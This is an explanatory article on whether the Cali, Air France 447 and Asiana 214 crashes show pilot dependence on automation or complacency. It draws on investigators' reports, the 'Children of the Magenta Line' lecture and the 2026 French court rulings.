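# Aviation accidents cited as evidence of automation dependence and complacency

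## What does it mean to say that pilots depend on automation?

Automation dependence is reliance on automation so habitual that a pilot flies poorly, or hesitates to fly, without it. Automation complacency is a separate failing in which a person checks an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Airline pilots are the standard example of both, since they spend much of a flight supervising machines that rarely fail and must sometimes take over from them at short notice. Most of the popular evidence comes from the crashes of Air France 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009, and Asiana 214, which struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. Writers often explain both crashes with the phrase "children of the magenta line", which comes from a 1997 training lecture.

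### Who and what flies the aircraft

An airliner has two pilots. The "pilot flying" controls the flight path, and the "pilot monitoring" checks it and handles the radio, the checklists and most other tasks. The captain can take either role, and often monitors while the first officer flies.

The autopilot moves the flight controls to hold or follow a chosen path. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust, often to hold a chosen speed. The flight director puts bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer to follow the computed path, but it doesn't move the controls. A pilot can therefore switch off the autopilot, fly by hand and still be following a computer. The flight management computer stores the planned route and, through the autopilot, can send the aircraft along it for hours. Many cockpit displays show that route as a magenta line.

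The autopilot and autothrottle behave differently depending on their mode. One mode holds a compass heading, another descends at a fixed number of feet per minute, and another follows the stored route. Small lettering on the main display shows the current mode, which can change without a new command from either pilot.

### Four different failures

Suppose an airliner is descending too fast towards high ground at night, and nobody corrects it in time. The claim that the crew depended on automation could mean at least four things.

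The pilot flying may notice a problem and disconnect the autopilot but then handle the aircraft clumsily, or may delay disconnecting it because hand flying has become unfamiliar. This is lost skill, or dependence in the strict sense. In a survey that the Flight Safety Foundation published, a third of the 105 answers to one question called the decline of traditional flying skills a significant issue in daily flying. These answers show that some pilots are concerned about losing skill, but they don't measure pilots' skill.

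Pilots can be complacent about automation even if their manual flying skills are as good as ever. For example, neither pilot might look at the altimeter for two minutes because the autopilot has levelled off correctly on every flight they can remember.

A pilot who is watching the instruments can also make the mistake of following an automated cue without checking it against other information, which is usually called automation bias. For example, the pilot might follow flight director bars that point down even though the chart shows a mountain.

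Pilots can also misunderstand the system, and the classic form of this is mode error. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode while the device is in another. On the early Airbus A320, for example, a single knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who dialed in 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, would get 3,300 feet per minute if the system was in the other mode, which at approach speed is roughly four times the intended rate.

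It matters whether an accident involved lost skill, complacency, automation bias or mode error, because the remedies differ (respectively, more hand flying, better monitoring habits, cross-checking and clearer displays). To test for lost skill, an investigator could ask similar pilots to fly the same manoeuvre by hand in a simulator, with warning and without time pressure. If they fly it well, lost skill was probably not the problem. To show complacency, an investigator needs a record of where the pilots looked and a standard for how often they should have looked. Evidence of automation bias would be that contrary information was in plain view and that pilots do better without the misleading cue. Mode error leaves the clearest trace, because flight recorders store both the active mode and the pilots' inputs, so investigators can check whether inputs that made no sense in the active mode would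 have made sense in another.

Crash investigators usually have flight data and cockpit voice recordings, but they rarely know where the pilots were looking. Complacency is therefore the hardest of the four to establish from an accident, though unfortunately it is also very easy to allege.

### Vanderburgh's lecture

Warren Vanderburgh flew for 27 years in the US Air Force and spent 32 at American Airlines, where he taught at the training academy in Dallas. According to *Stepping down in automation*, an Air Facts Journal article by a pilot with 18 years on the Boeing 757, the airline asked him in 1996 to address a series of accidents, incidents and rule violations that seemed to result from "automation dependency". The surviving video is of the class he gave in April 1997, "Children of the Magenta Line".

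It also grew out of a course American was building in recovering aircraft from dangerous attitudes. In *AA Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program (AAMP)*, Ahern, the airline's vice president for safety, traces the course to a 1996 review of accidents to large jets worldwide. FlightGlobal's *American's upset training* singles out the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which US investigators attributed to a rudder that swung over without a command. Vanderburgh taught on this course too, and the claim that automation dependency had helped lead crews into critical attitudes connected the two subjects.

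Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA* describes the seminar's particular concern as the reprogramming of flight management computers when time is short and workload high. Deener writes in *Magenta line*, an article for the American pilots' association AOPA, that the airline was seeing more and more incidents in which crews had their heads down over the computer, ran out of mental capacity and lost track of the aircraft. Vanderburgh complained that pilots had come to feel the aircraft would not fly without the magenta line on the map and the magenta steering cue pointing towards it.

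Vanderburgh sorted automation into three levels. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, the pilot gives the autopilot short-term instructions, such as a heading or a rate of descent. At the highest, the flight management computer directs the autopilot along the stored route. (MITRE, an American research organisation, notes that some aircraft operators use only three levels, while a well-known research scale has ten.) His rule was to use the level that suits the task and step down when the situation changes quickly or workload climbs. Under this rule, a crew that receives a new route during a descent would set a simple heading and descent rate on the autopilot before typing in the route. A crew that needs to avoid another aircraft would fly by hand; Vanderburgh described a pilot who had instead tried to do this by adjusting the autopilot's vertical speed. A pilot at low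 altitude who asks "What's it doing now?" would disconnect the automation, stabilise the flight path and work out the computer's behaviour later.

A software engineer copied out one of the slides in the blog post *Children of the Magenta* (2013). The slide warned that crews had the opposite habit of going back to the autopilot to rescue a deteriorating situation, although no autopilot or autothrottle can recover an aircraft from a critical attitude.

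The middle level is the autopilot, and the highest level remains the right one for long quiet stretches, so this is not a rejection of automation. Vanderburgh criticised the training and airline policy that had encouraged pilots to see themselves as "automation managers", rather than accusing a generation of laziness, and he included himself when he said that "we have become" children of the magenta. In the forum thread *Children of Magenta*, an anonymous pilot whom American hired in 1991 recalled that, before the end of 1995, training on the 757 and 767 had emphasised work with the flight management computer. That is one person's memory, but it is consistent with Vanderburgh's criticism of training. Deener observes that the phrase has since become an insult for pilots who cannot really fly, a meaning quite different from the lecture's.

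The lecture's best-known figure, 68 percent, is the share of accidents, incidents and violations that Vanderburgh and colleagues attributed to mismanagement of automation. It comes from the airline's internal review, and neither the list of events nor the classification rules seem to be public. The reviewers may have begun with events that already looked automation-related, as the 1996 assignment suggests, which would almost guarantee a high share. There is also no comparison with uneventful flights, on which crews use the same equipment most of the time. "Mismanagement" includes typing errors and mode errors as well as lost skill, so even an accurate 68 percent would not measure how many pilots had become dependent.

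An airline pilot with 24,000 hours, commenting under the Air Facts article, sees a problem even with the lowest level. Pilots who fly by hand with the flight director on are only keeping the bars centred. They practise smooth control but not scanning the instruments and working out what the aircraft needs, which the commenter regards as the skill that fades. If that is right, advice to do "more hand flying" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the flight director should be on.

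### American 965

The accident closest to the lecture happened to the same airline sixteen months earlier. On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami, running about two hours late, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between mountain ranges. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the last five minutes of the flight.

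The controller, who had no radar, offered a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the planned approach to runway 01. The pilots agreed in four seconds. "We'll have to scramble to get down," said the first officer, who was flying the aircraft. They now had to find a new chart, reprogram the computer and descend quickly. The approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua, but the captain had just entered a direct course to Cali, which removed all intermediate points from the computer's display. He was still looking for Tulua after the aircraft had passed it.

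The next beacon was Rozo, close to the runway, and the approach chart labelled it "R". One of the pilots entered R and accepted the first beacon on the list. But in the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá some 132 miles away, and the pilots had to type Rozo's full name to select it. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a solid magenta line ran off the map towards the east-northeast. The aircraft turned left to follow its new course and flew towards the mountains for about a minute, still descending. "Where are we?" asked the first officer. The crew then turned back towards the runway's extended centreline, but there was now high ground in between. The terrain alarm sounded about thirteen seconds before the recording ended. The crew applied full power and raised the nose but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose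 height. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

Several of the four failures appear here. The pilots acted on an automated entry without verifying it, against company procedure, which looks like automation bias. They also misunderstood the system, though strictly their confusion was about a database rather than a mode. They had arguably lost some skill in navigation, though not in handling the aircraft. Aeronautica Civil thought that pilots who rely only on computer-generated maps can lose the ability to realise quickly that a beacon is behind them, and that this partly explained the trouble with Tulua. Both men had flown fighters in the Air Force, so they are poor examples of pilots who never learned to fly. Complacency fits worst because, although nobody monitored the flight path for over a minute, the crew was overloaded, having put itself in that position by accepting the runway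 and never reconsidering.

American had already taught well over 95 percent of its pilots about a similar crash, that of a Thai Airways Airbus near Kathmandu in 1992. It had also begun telling them to turn to their charts and partly or completely disengage the flight management computer when it was adding to the confusion. The Cali pilots had probably attended that training. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about over-reliance and advising them to turn off the automation "is insufficient", because pilots who have lost track of the situation cannot be expected to notice that they have. Vanderburgh's rule about stepping down has the same weakness, since the pilot has to recognise when to apply it. His version is at least more concrete than a general warning, because a pilot can catch himself saying "What's it doing now?", and the Cali crew said things very like it. Whether that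 is enough under pressure would have to be tested, and the lecture's popularity is not evidence that it is.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

American Airlines' guide for pilots flying to Latin America had told them that "the greatest danger is pilot complacency". That warning is hard to act on, and some researchers think the problem is the concept of complacency itself.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the phenomenon into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. The first two problems are easy to see when people say that a crew missed the warning signs because they were complacent,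 then cite the missed signs as evidence of complacency. No crash could count against an explanation of that form. Dekker and Hollnagel would have researchers put less weight on inferred states of mind and describe the characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the critics had ignored a large body of experiments. They defended the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argue that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from how well the person performs. The last point matters most because it keeps the explanation from being circular. Trust is more than a name for the bad outcome if it can be high on a flight where nothing goes wrong.

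Complacency is not among the three concepts that the reply defends, although people sometimes cite this exchange as though it settled the status of complacency. The reply's argument does apply if complacency means something observable. For example, eye-tracking data could refute the claim that "the pilots checked the airspeed every forty seconds when its possible failures called for every ten." Such a claim requires a defensible standard for how often to check, which is difficult but possible to set. The word can therefore be useful in a laboratory. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still seems to me to hold for an accident report with no data on where the pilots looked. They have continued to criticize the field, most recently in *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024).

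### Breakdowns between crew and machine

Woods and Sarter had already argued that these accidents are breakdowns of coordination within a single team of people and machines, rather than the fault of pilots or automation alone. The typical symptom is an "automation surprise", in which the system does something other than what the crew expects. They found from simulator studies, incident reports and surveys that crews mostly notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, when it may be too late to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

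The Cali accident matches most of this. The pilots did not know how the database handled the letter R, and points disappeared from the map though no one had asked to remove them. The fatal turn fits less well, because a pilot had commanded it. Woods and Sarter praise the moving map, the display that carries the magenta line, as a model of good feedback because it shows at a glance where the aircraft is going. At Cali it showed the route clearly but did not show the mountains. A display that shows the route well can also lead pilots to rely on it for avoiding terrain.

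Woods and Sarter also criticise designs that offer only fully automatic or fully manual operation, because a person who takes over by hand must handle a worsening situation just as they lose the machine's help. Vanderburgh's middle level partly avoids this problem, since a pilot who selects a heading keeps the autopilot and gives up only the stored route. But stepping down a level changes only what the pilot does. Woods and Sarter want the machine to give earlier and clearer signs of trouble, and airlines to spend more on training, though commercial pressure pushes them to spend less.

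The weakness of the coordination view is that it can fit almost any accident, because every accident has several contributors and some of them will involve an interface. Like "complacency", "poor coordination" can become a label that doesn't explain the accident when it is applied to a single crash after the fact. The view avoids this problem only where it makes specific predictions that can be tested in a simulator, for instance that crews will notice an unexpected mode change sooner on a better display.

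## What brought down Air France 447, and was it dependence on automation?

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board, and hit the Atlantic less than four hours later. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, but both flight recorders had survived. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, used them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). That detail makes it possible to check the popular explanation against what the pilots did.

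### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The autopilot had flown the Airbus A330 since about four minutes after takeoff. At 02:02 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the pilot monitoring was 37 and had 6,547. They were at 35,000 feet and expecting turbulence. At about 02:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

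An A330 measures airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Flight 447. At 02:10:05 the measured speeds fell and the autopilot disconnected, followed within seconds by the autothrottle. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In normal law the computers keep the wing below the stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law the pilot gets only a warning.

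A gust had started the aircraft rolling to the right when the pilot flying said, "I have the controls." He moved the stick left and back, made large roll inputs almost from stop to stop, and within ten seconds had raised the nose to 11 degrees, compared with about 2.5 in the cruise. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning was valid, but it sounded only twice, for less than a second each time, so it resembled a false alarm. The BEA calculates that it should have lasted longer, but the iced probes probably produced falsely low speed values, which raised the angle of attack at which the warning sounds.

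At 02:10:16 the pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds, and read out the change to alternate law. He then saw that they were climbing and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds, by which time the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots.

The stall warning returned at 02:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Within seconds the aircraft began to shake. The pilot flying selected maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. *Sustained Stall*, Lacagnina's (2012) article for the Flight Safety Foundation about the investigation, reports that neither pilot ever mentioned this warning or the shaking. The pilot monitoring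 briefly took control, and the pilot flying took it back without saying so.

When the captain returned, at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet per minute and its angle of attack was passing 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped, although the stall had deepened. The system ignores its angle of attack sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the airflow may be too weak for valid readings and could cause false alarms. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, which made the measured speeds valid again and restarted the warning.

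This quirk can't explain why the aircraft stalled, since the crew had already had 54 seconds of valid warning. It could well have discouraged a recovery, although the pattern was too inconsistent for the pilots to learn from. The warning restarted ten times, and the English edition of the report links two of those restarts to nose-up inputs. None of the three pilots had identified the stall by the time the aircraft struck the sea at 02:14:28, with its nose 16 degrees up.

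### The investigators' conclusions

The BEA describes the causes as a chain of events. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the pilot flying destabilised the aircraft, and the crew did not connect the loss of reliable airspeed with the procedure for it. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb late, and the pilot flying did too little to correct it. The crew then failed to recognise the approaching stall and, later, the stall itself. The BEA's explanations include the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude, the effect of startle, the lack of a clear display of the speed disagreement, and misleading flight director bars.

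Neither list names dependence or complacency, so the official report can't be cited as a finding of automation dependence. But investigators can describe dependence without using the word, and "no training in manual handling at high altitude" comes close to doing so.

### Other crews with the same fault

The probes had iced up before. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews on A330s and the closely related A340s filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed in the cruise, and after the crash the airline found six more incidents in its recorded data. In April 2009, the airline had decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first replacements arrived six days before the accident, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

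These incidents allowed the BEA to ask whether another crew would have responded in the same way, which it calls the substitution question. If the behaviour was peculiar to these pilots, changing the system would achieve little. If all of an airline's crews share it, the airline's training needs work. If crews everywhere share it, the problem probably lies in the design of the aircraft or the procedures.

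The investigators compared the accounts of crews from seventeen similar events. The crews had found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some were unsure which procedure to choose with so many warnings. Others were certain the speeds were wrong, so they thought a procedure for "unreliable" speeds did not apply. The crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many tended to regard it as inconsistent with the situation.

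All seventeen crews survived to give their accounts, but the comparison does not record how well they flew. A separate study does so for thirteen events, two of which are among the seventeen. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and every crew got the autopilot back. Altitude varied by about a thousand feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings.

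The closest precedent is a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which the BEA discusses separately because there was no crew report. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. But they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Another crew would probably have skipped the procedure too, and might well have doubted the stall warning. These responses were so common among other pilots that it makes little sense to blame the two copilots personally for them. But another crew would probably not have kept pulling the nose up through almost a minute of stall warning, since none of the thirteen other crews did. This is evidence against the idea that any crew would have crashed.

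Even so, the remedy isn't necessarily better pilots. Crews respond this way only once in a few dozen failures, but if an airline lets the failure recur, one of its crews will eventually do so. No one knew beforehand which crew it would be.

### Lost skill, or skill never taught

The case for automation dependence seems strongest in the first ten seconds. In the BEA's simulation, an aircraft with no inputs from the pilot flying rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude, so it was his handling that turned a temporary instrument fault into an emergency.

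Alternate law accounts for some of this. In the version the aircraft had entered, the stick moved the roll controls directly instead of setting a roll rate, so the response was unfamiliar. But in pitch, where the fatal error occurred, the stick worked much as before. Startle is another possible cause. Lacagnina quotes the investigators' view that startle makes the first nose-up input fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence.

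The pilot flying could have lost a skill only if he once had it. All three pilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure in a simulator in the fifteen months before the crash, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before it. But the exercise took place just after takeoff, with the aircraft in normal law and no alarms. Their recorded A330 and A340 training included no other exercise of this kind. Lacagnina reports that pilots typically learned to respond to stall indications at low altitude, by applying full thrust and holding the nose up. At 37,500 feet, only lowering the nose could have worked. The pilot flying may have been using the low-altitude response he had learned at an altitude where it was wrong.

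Pascal Weil, who represented Air France during the appeal trial, said that the airline had the means to teach high-altitude handling but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary" (Daily Sabah, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). It therefore seems more accurate to say that the pilots were never taught this skill than that they lost it. Automation still played a part, because an autopilot that flies the whole cruise leaves pilots no chance to learn on the job what simulator sessions omit. This is closer to dependence by the airline than by the pilots. The usual advice to fly more by hand would not have filled this gap unless pilots did so at cruising altitude.

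There is some evidence of a wider decline. In 2006 an internal Air France commission reviewed events since 1985 and concluded that the piloting abilities of long-haul pilots, and of those without earlier flying experience, were "sometimes weak". It also noted a loss of common sense and general aeronautical knowledge. This is the best support in the BEA's report for the popular account. But "sometimes weak" is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the commission ranked situational awareness, decision-making and teamwork as by far the largest contributor to the events it reviewed.

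The captain also complicates the argument that dependence on automation caused the crash. He had nearly 11,000 hours, had qualified as an instructor on private aircraft and held a rating for mountain airfields, so he was not a pilot who had learned only to follow the automation. He did not identify the stall either, but he returned to the cockpit when the aircraft was already falling and had missed everything that led up to it.

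### Complacency

Complacency is a poor explanation for this crash. In the minutes before the automation disconnected, the two copilots were adjusting the radar, discussing the temperature and warning the cabin crew about turbulence. When it disconnected, an alarm sounded and the pilot flying took over at once. Within eleven seconds, his colleague had reported that they had lost the airspeed readings.

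The captain is a better candidate for complacency in the everyday sense. Lacagnina reports that he seemed unresponsive to the pilot flying's worries about the weather, and that the investigators thought he probably regarded the conditions as normal because he had crossed the area many times. But that would be complacency about storms, which is not evidence of how he supervised machines.

### The flight director bars

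The flight director bars reappear automatically when two of the measured speeds agree again, unless the crew has switched them off. This is why the unreliable airspeed procedure requires the crew to switch them off. Nobody did, and the bars disappeared and returned several times.

The flight director's vertical guidance came back in a mode that holds a set rate of climb or descent. The BEA calculated that its bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute from 02:10:26 to 02:10:36, and of 1,400 feet per minute from 02:10:47 to 02:11:40. The second period covers almost all of the continuous stall warning. Following the bars would have kept the nose up, and as the aircraft went from climbing to falling, they would have indicated that the nose should go higher still. The BEA thought the bars might explain why the pilot flying did not lower the nose enough.

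This is the most specific evidence of automation bias in the case, but it shows only that the flight director bars could have influenced the pilot at the time, because no one knows whether he was looking at them. The bars also can't explain why he first pulled the nose up. They directed him to hold the cruising altitude until 02:10:08, then disappeared for nine seconds, and he was raising the nose throughout. His colleague also kept telling him to descend, which contradicted the bars. It seems plausible that the bars prolonged a mistake he had already made.

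### An aircraft that could not stall

Many pilots believed that an Airbus of this kind could not stall, which is true only in normal law, where the computers limit the angle of attack even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law the same input will stall the aircraft. The crew's behaviour therefore meets the usual test for mode error, because their inputs made no sense in alternate law but would have been survivable in normal law. The pilot monitoring had read out the change of law, but there is no sign that either man considered how it changed the effect of the stick.

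This belief also gives a pilot a reason to dismiss a stall warning, and Air France's earlier incidents had given its pilots another. Seven of the airline's nine incident reports mentioned a stall warning. In November 2008 the airline told its A330 and A340 pilots in a bulletin about such incidents that crews had reported no sensation of approaching a stall "despite the activation of the stall warning". The statement was accurate and probably meant to inform, but a reader could easily have concluded that the warning was part of the fault.

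A mistaken belief that the aircraft was going too fast is a serious alternative to mode error. The pilot flying later reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suggests that he held this belief. The BEA notes that pilots saw overspeed as a grave danger, partly because of what their theory courses had taught them about older aircraft. Pulling the nose up is a reasonable response to overspeed in either control law. The pilot could have been mistaken about both speed and stalling, and the recordings can't separate the two beliefs.

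### The safety model

William Langewiesche's 2014 *Vanity Fair* article on the crash is a well-known version of the popular reading, in which automation makes emergencies rarer but leaves ordinary pilots less able to handle those that remain.

The BEA located the weakness in aviation's "safety model", the assumptions and provisions meant to keep a flight safe after a fault. The model relies on a surprised crew to control the aircraft first, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that surprise can leave a crew unable to control the aircraft or diagnose the fault, in which case the procedures no longer protect the flight.

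They also list the conditions the model depends on. The signs of a problem must stand out, be credible, and point quickly to the right procedure. Crews must have rehearsed the immediate actions until they are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different action. On Air France 447 the autopilot alarm stood out. But no message indicated that the speeds disagreed, crews had reason to distrust the stall warning, and the flight director bars pointed the wrong way.

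Even the procedure was ambiguous. It required pilots to act immediately from memory only if the fault endangered the flight, and Airbus had told Air France that the fault did not endanger a flight in cruise.

On both readings, pilots meet such faults too rarely to be good at handling them. The readings differ on how much it would help to have more skilled pilots. The thirteen uneventful flights suggest that ordinary handling was usually enough, which favours the popular reading a little. But those crews did not apply the procedure, so the protection the industry thought it had was missing on all thirteen flights, which favours the BEA's reading.

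### The manslaughter convictions

French courts spent seventeen years on a similar question. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some acts of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittals and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, which some reports wrongly described as a fine for each passenger.

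The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) summarizes the faults behind its decision. The court found that Airbus had not provided a message explaining the fault in its first seconds, and had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. Airbus had also classed the probe failure as "major", when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft, and had been slow to inform airlines. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately for this failure and had made poor use of its crews' incident reports.

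Some of this overlaps closely with the investigators' findings, but the court was more confident that the crew could have recovered. It held that a stall recovery procedure would have allowed them to react properly, and cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The investigators, as Lacagnina quotes them, thought that by then only an exceptionally purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could "perhaps" have recovered. A recovery procedure also helps only pilots who know that they have stalled, and these pilots did not. Training that came with the procedure might have helped them recognize the stall.

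DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", but the court's summary does not clear the pilots of mistakes. In it, the court finds that each company's faults contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly, and rejects the defence that only the pilots were to blame. The court also assumes that the crew did not react as the situation required, since it explains what would have enabled them to.

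The criminal court had to decide whether the two companies on trial had committed faults that caused the deaths. The BEA investigates only to improve safety, and states that it does not apportion blame or liability. It can therefore list a pilot's inputs among the causes without calling him culpable, and a court can accept that finding and still convict his employer. Neither the court nor the BEA had to decide whether the pilots depended on automation.

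Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus said in its statement on the day of the ruling, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that it wanted the legal questions reviewed, and pointed out that the decision contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

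## Why did Asiana 214 hit the seawall, and would more hand flying have helped?

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of the runway while landing at San Francisco in clear weather on the morning of 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The autothrottle had stayed switched on but stopped controlling the aircraft's speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. On Air France 447, by contrast, an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected.

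The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Albright's *Case study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints the report's second-by-second chronology. Both pilots at the controls were new to their roles (Lacagnina, *Mismanaged Descent*, 2014). The pilot flying was 45 and had been an Airbus A320 captain. Only 33.5 of his 9,684 flying hours were in the 777. The pilot monitoring was 49 and had 3,208 hours in the 777, but this was his first flight as an instructor. A first officer sat behind them as an observer.

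### The high approach

The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilot flying had to judge the descent himself. He had never done this in a 777 outside a simulator. He told investigators he had been "very concerned" about it, according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013).

Airliners usually approach at about three degrees, descending about 300 feet per nautical mile. Fourteen miles out, the 777 was close to that path. Then the controller told the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the airport. The autopilot was in "flight level change" mode, which controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the pilot flying selected the lower speed, the nose came up and the descent slowed to about 300 feet per minute. He switched to a mode that holds a set rate of descent and chose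 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow to regain the path. Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was still about 400 feet too high.

Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later flew the approach in a simulator from that point. They could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed. When they started at the correct height and the same speed, they succeeded every time. The crew had therefore made the landing difficult before anyone misunderstood the autothrottle.

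### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

The pilot flying had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around. Less than a minute later, at about 1,550 feet, he selected flight level change again to descend faster. But this mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was now above it, so the nose rose and the autothrottle began moving the thrust levers forward for a climb.

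About three seconds later, he disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers back overrode the autothrottle and put it into HOLD, a mode in which its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The word HOLD appeared on both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds. The pilot monitoring was busy with the flaps, and the pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, as Asiana's procedures required.

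The pilot flying pulled the levers back and let go, believing that the autothrottle would then resume control of the speed. This was a clear mode error, since the same action would have been fine in the autothrottle's speed mode.

Turning off one more switch would then have undone the crew's mistake. Each pilot has a flight director with its own switch, and while either is on, the system keeps its current mode. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the system clears that mode and the autothrottle returns to controlling speed. It would have held the 137 knots the pilots had selected.

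Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off for a visual approach and then switching the pilot monitoring's back on. Both pilots later said they had done this, but the recorded data show that only the pilot flying's flight director went off. If both had been off at the same time, even briefly, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed, and the crew might never have known that it had stopped.

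### The last 35 seconds

Asiana required crews to have a stable approach by 500 feet or go around. At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, and the guidance lights beside the runway showed that it was only slightly high. But the engines were idling, the aircraft was still slowing down, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
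|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Engines idle, approach not stable |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Aircraft slightly below the path |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four guidance lights red |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | about 110 | Pilot monitoring adds thrust |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Stall warning active |

The pilot flying feared that he would fail his training flight if all four lights turned red, so he raised the nose to stay on the path. With the engines idling, this slowed the aircraft further. At about 200 feet, the pilot monitoring saw that the speed was around 120 knots and wondered whether the autothrottle was working. Nobody began a go-around until the aircraft was below 100 feet, by which point it could no longer climb away. The NTSB's William Bramble suggested that each pilot had thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting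 Impact*).

Continuing the unstable approach below 500 feet was a mistake, but a very common one. The NTSB cites industry statistics in which crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to landing.

### The findings and the headlines

The probable cause has four parts. The crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and they were late to go around once they knew they were too low and slow. The NTSB added five contributing factors:

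- The autothrottle, autopilot and flight director were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made mode error more likely.
- The pilots did not communicate and coordinate in the standard way when using these systems.
- The pilot flying had too little training in planning and flying visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised him inadequately.
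- The crew was tired, which probably made their performance worse.

Automation reliance is in neither list. It appears in a separate finding as one of four likely reasons the crew monitored airspeed poorly, along with expectancy, workload and fatigue.

Over-reliance on automation was much more prominent on the day the NTSB announced its conclusions. Lowy and Mendoza's *Asiana Crash Investigators Point to Pilot Mismanagement, Confusion in SFO Incident* (2014) quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014) names over-reliance as one of the two main causes. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), is closer to the official wording.

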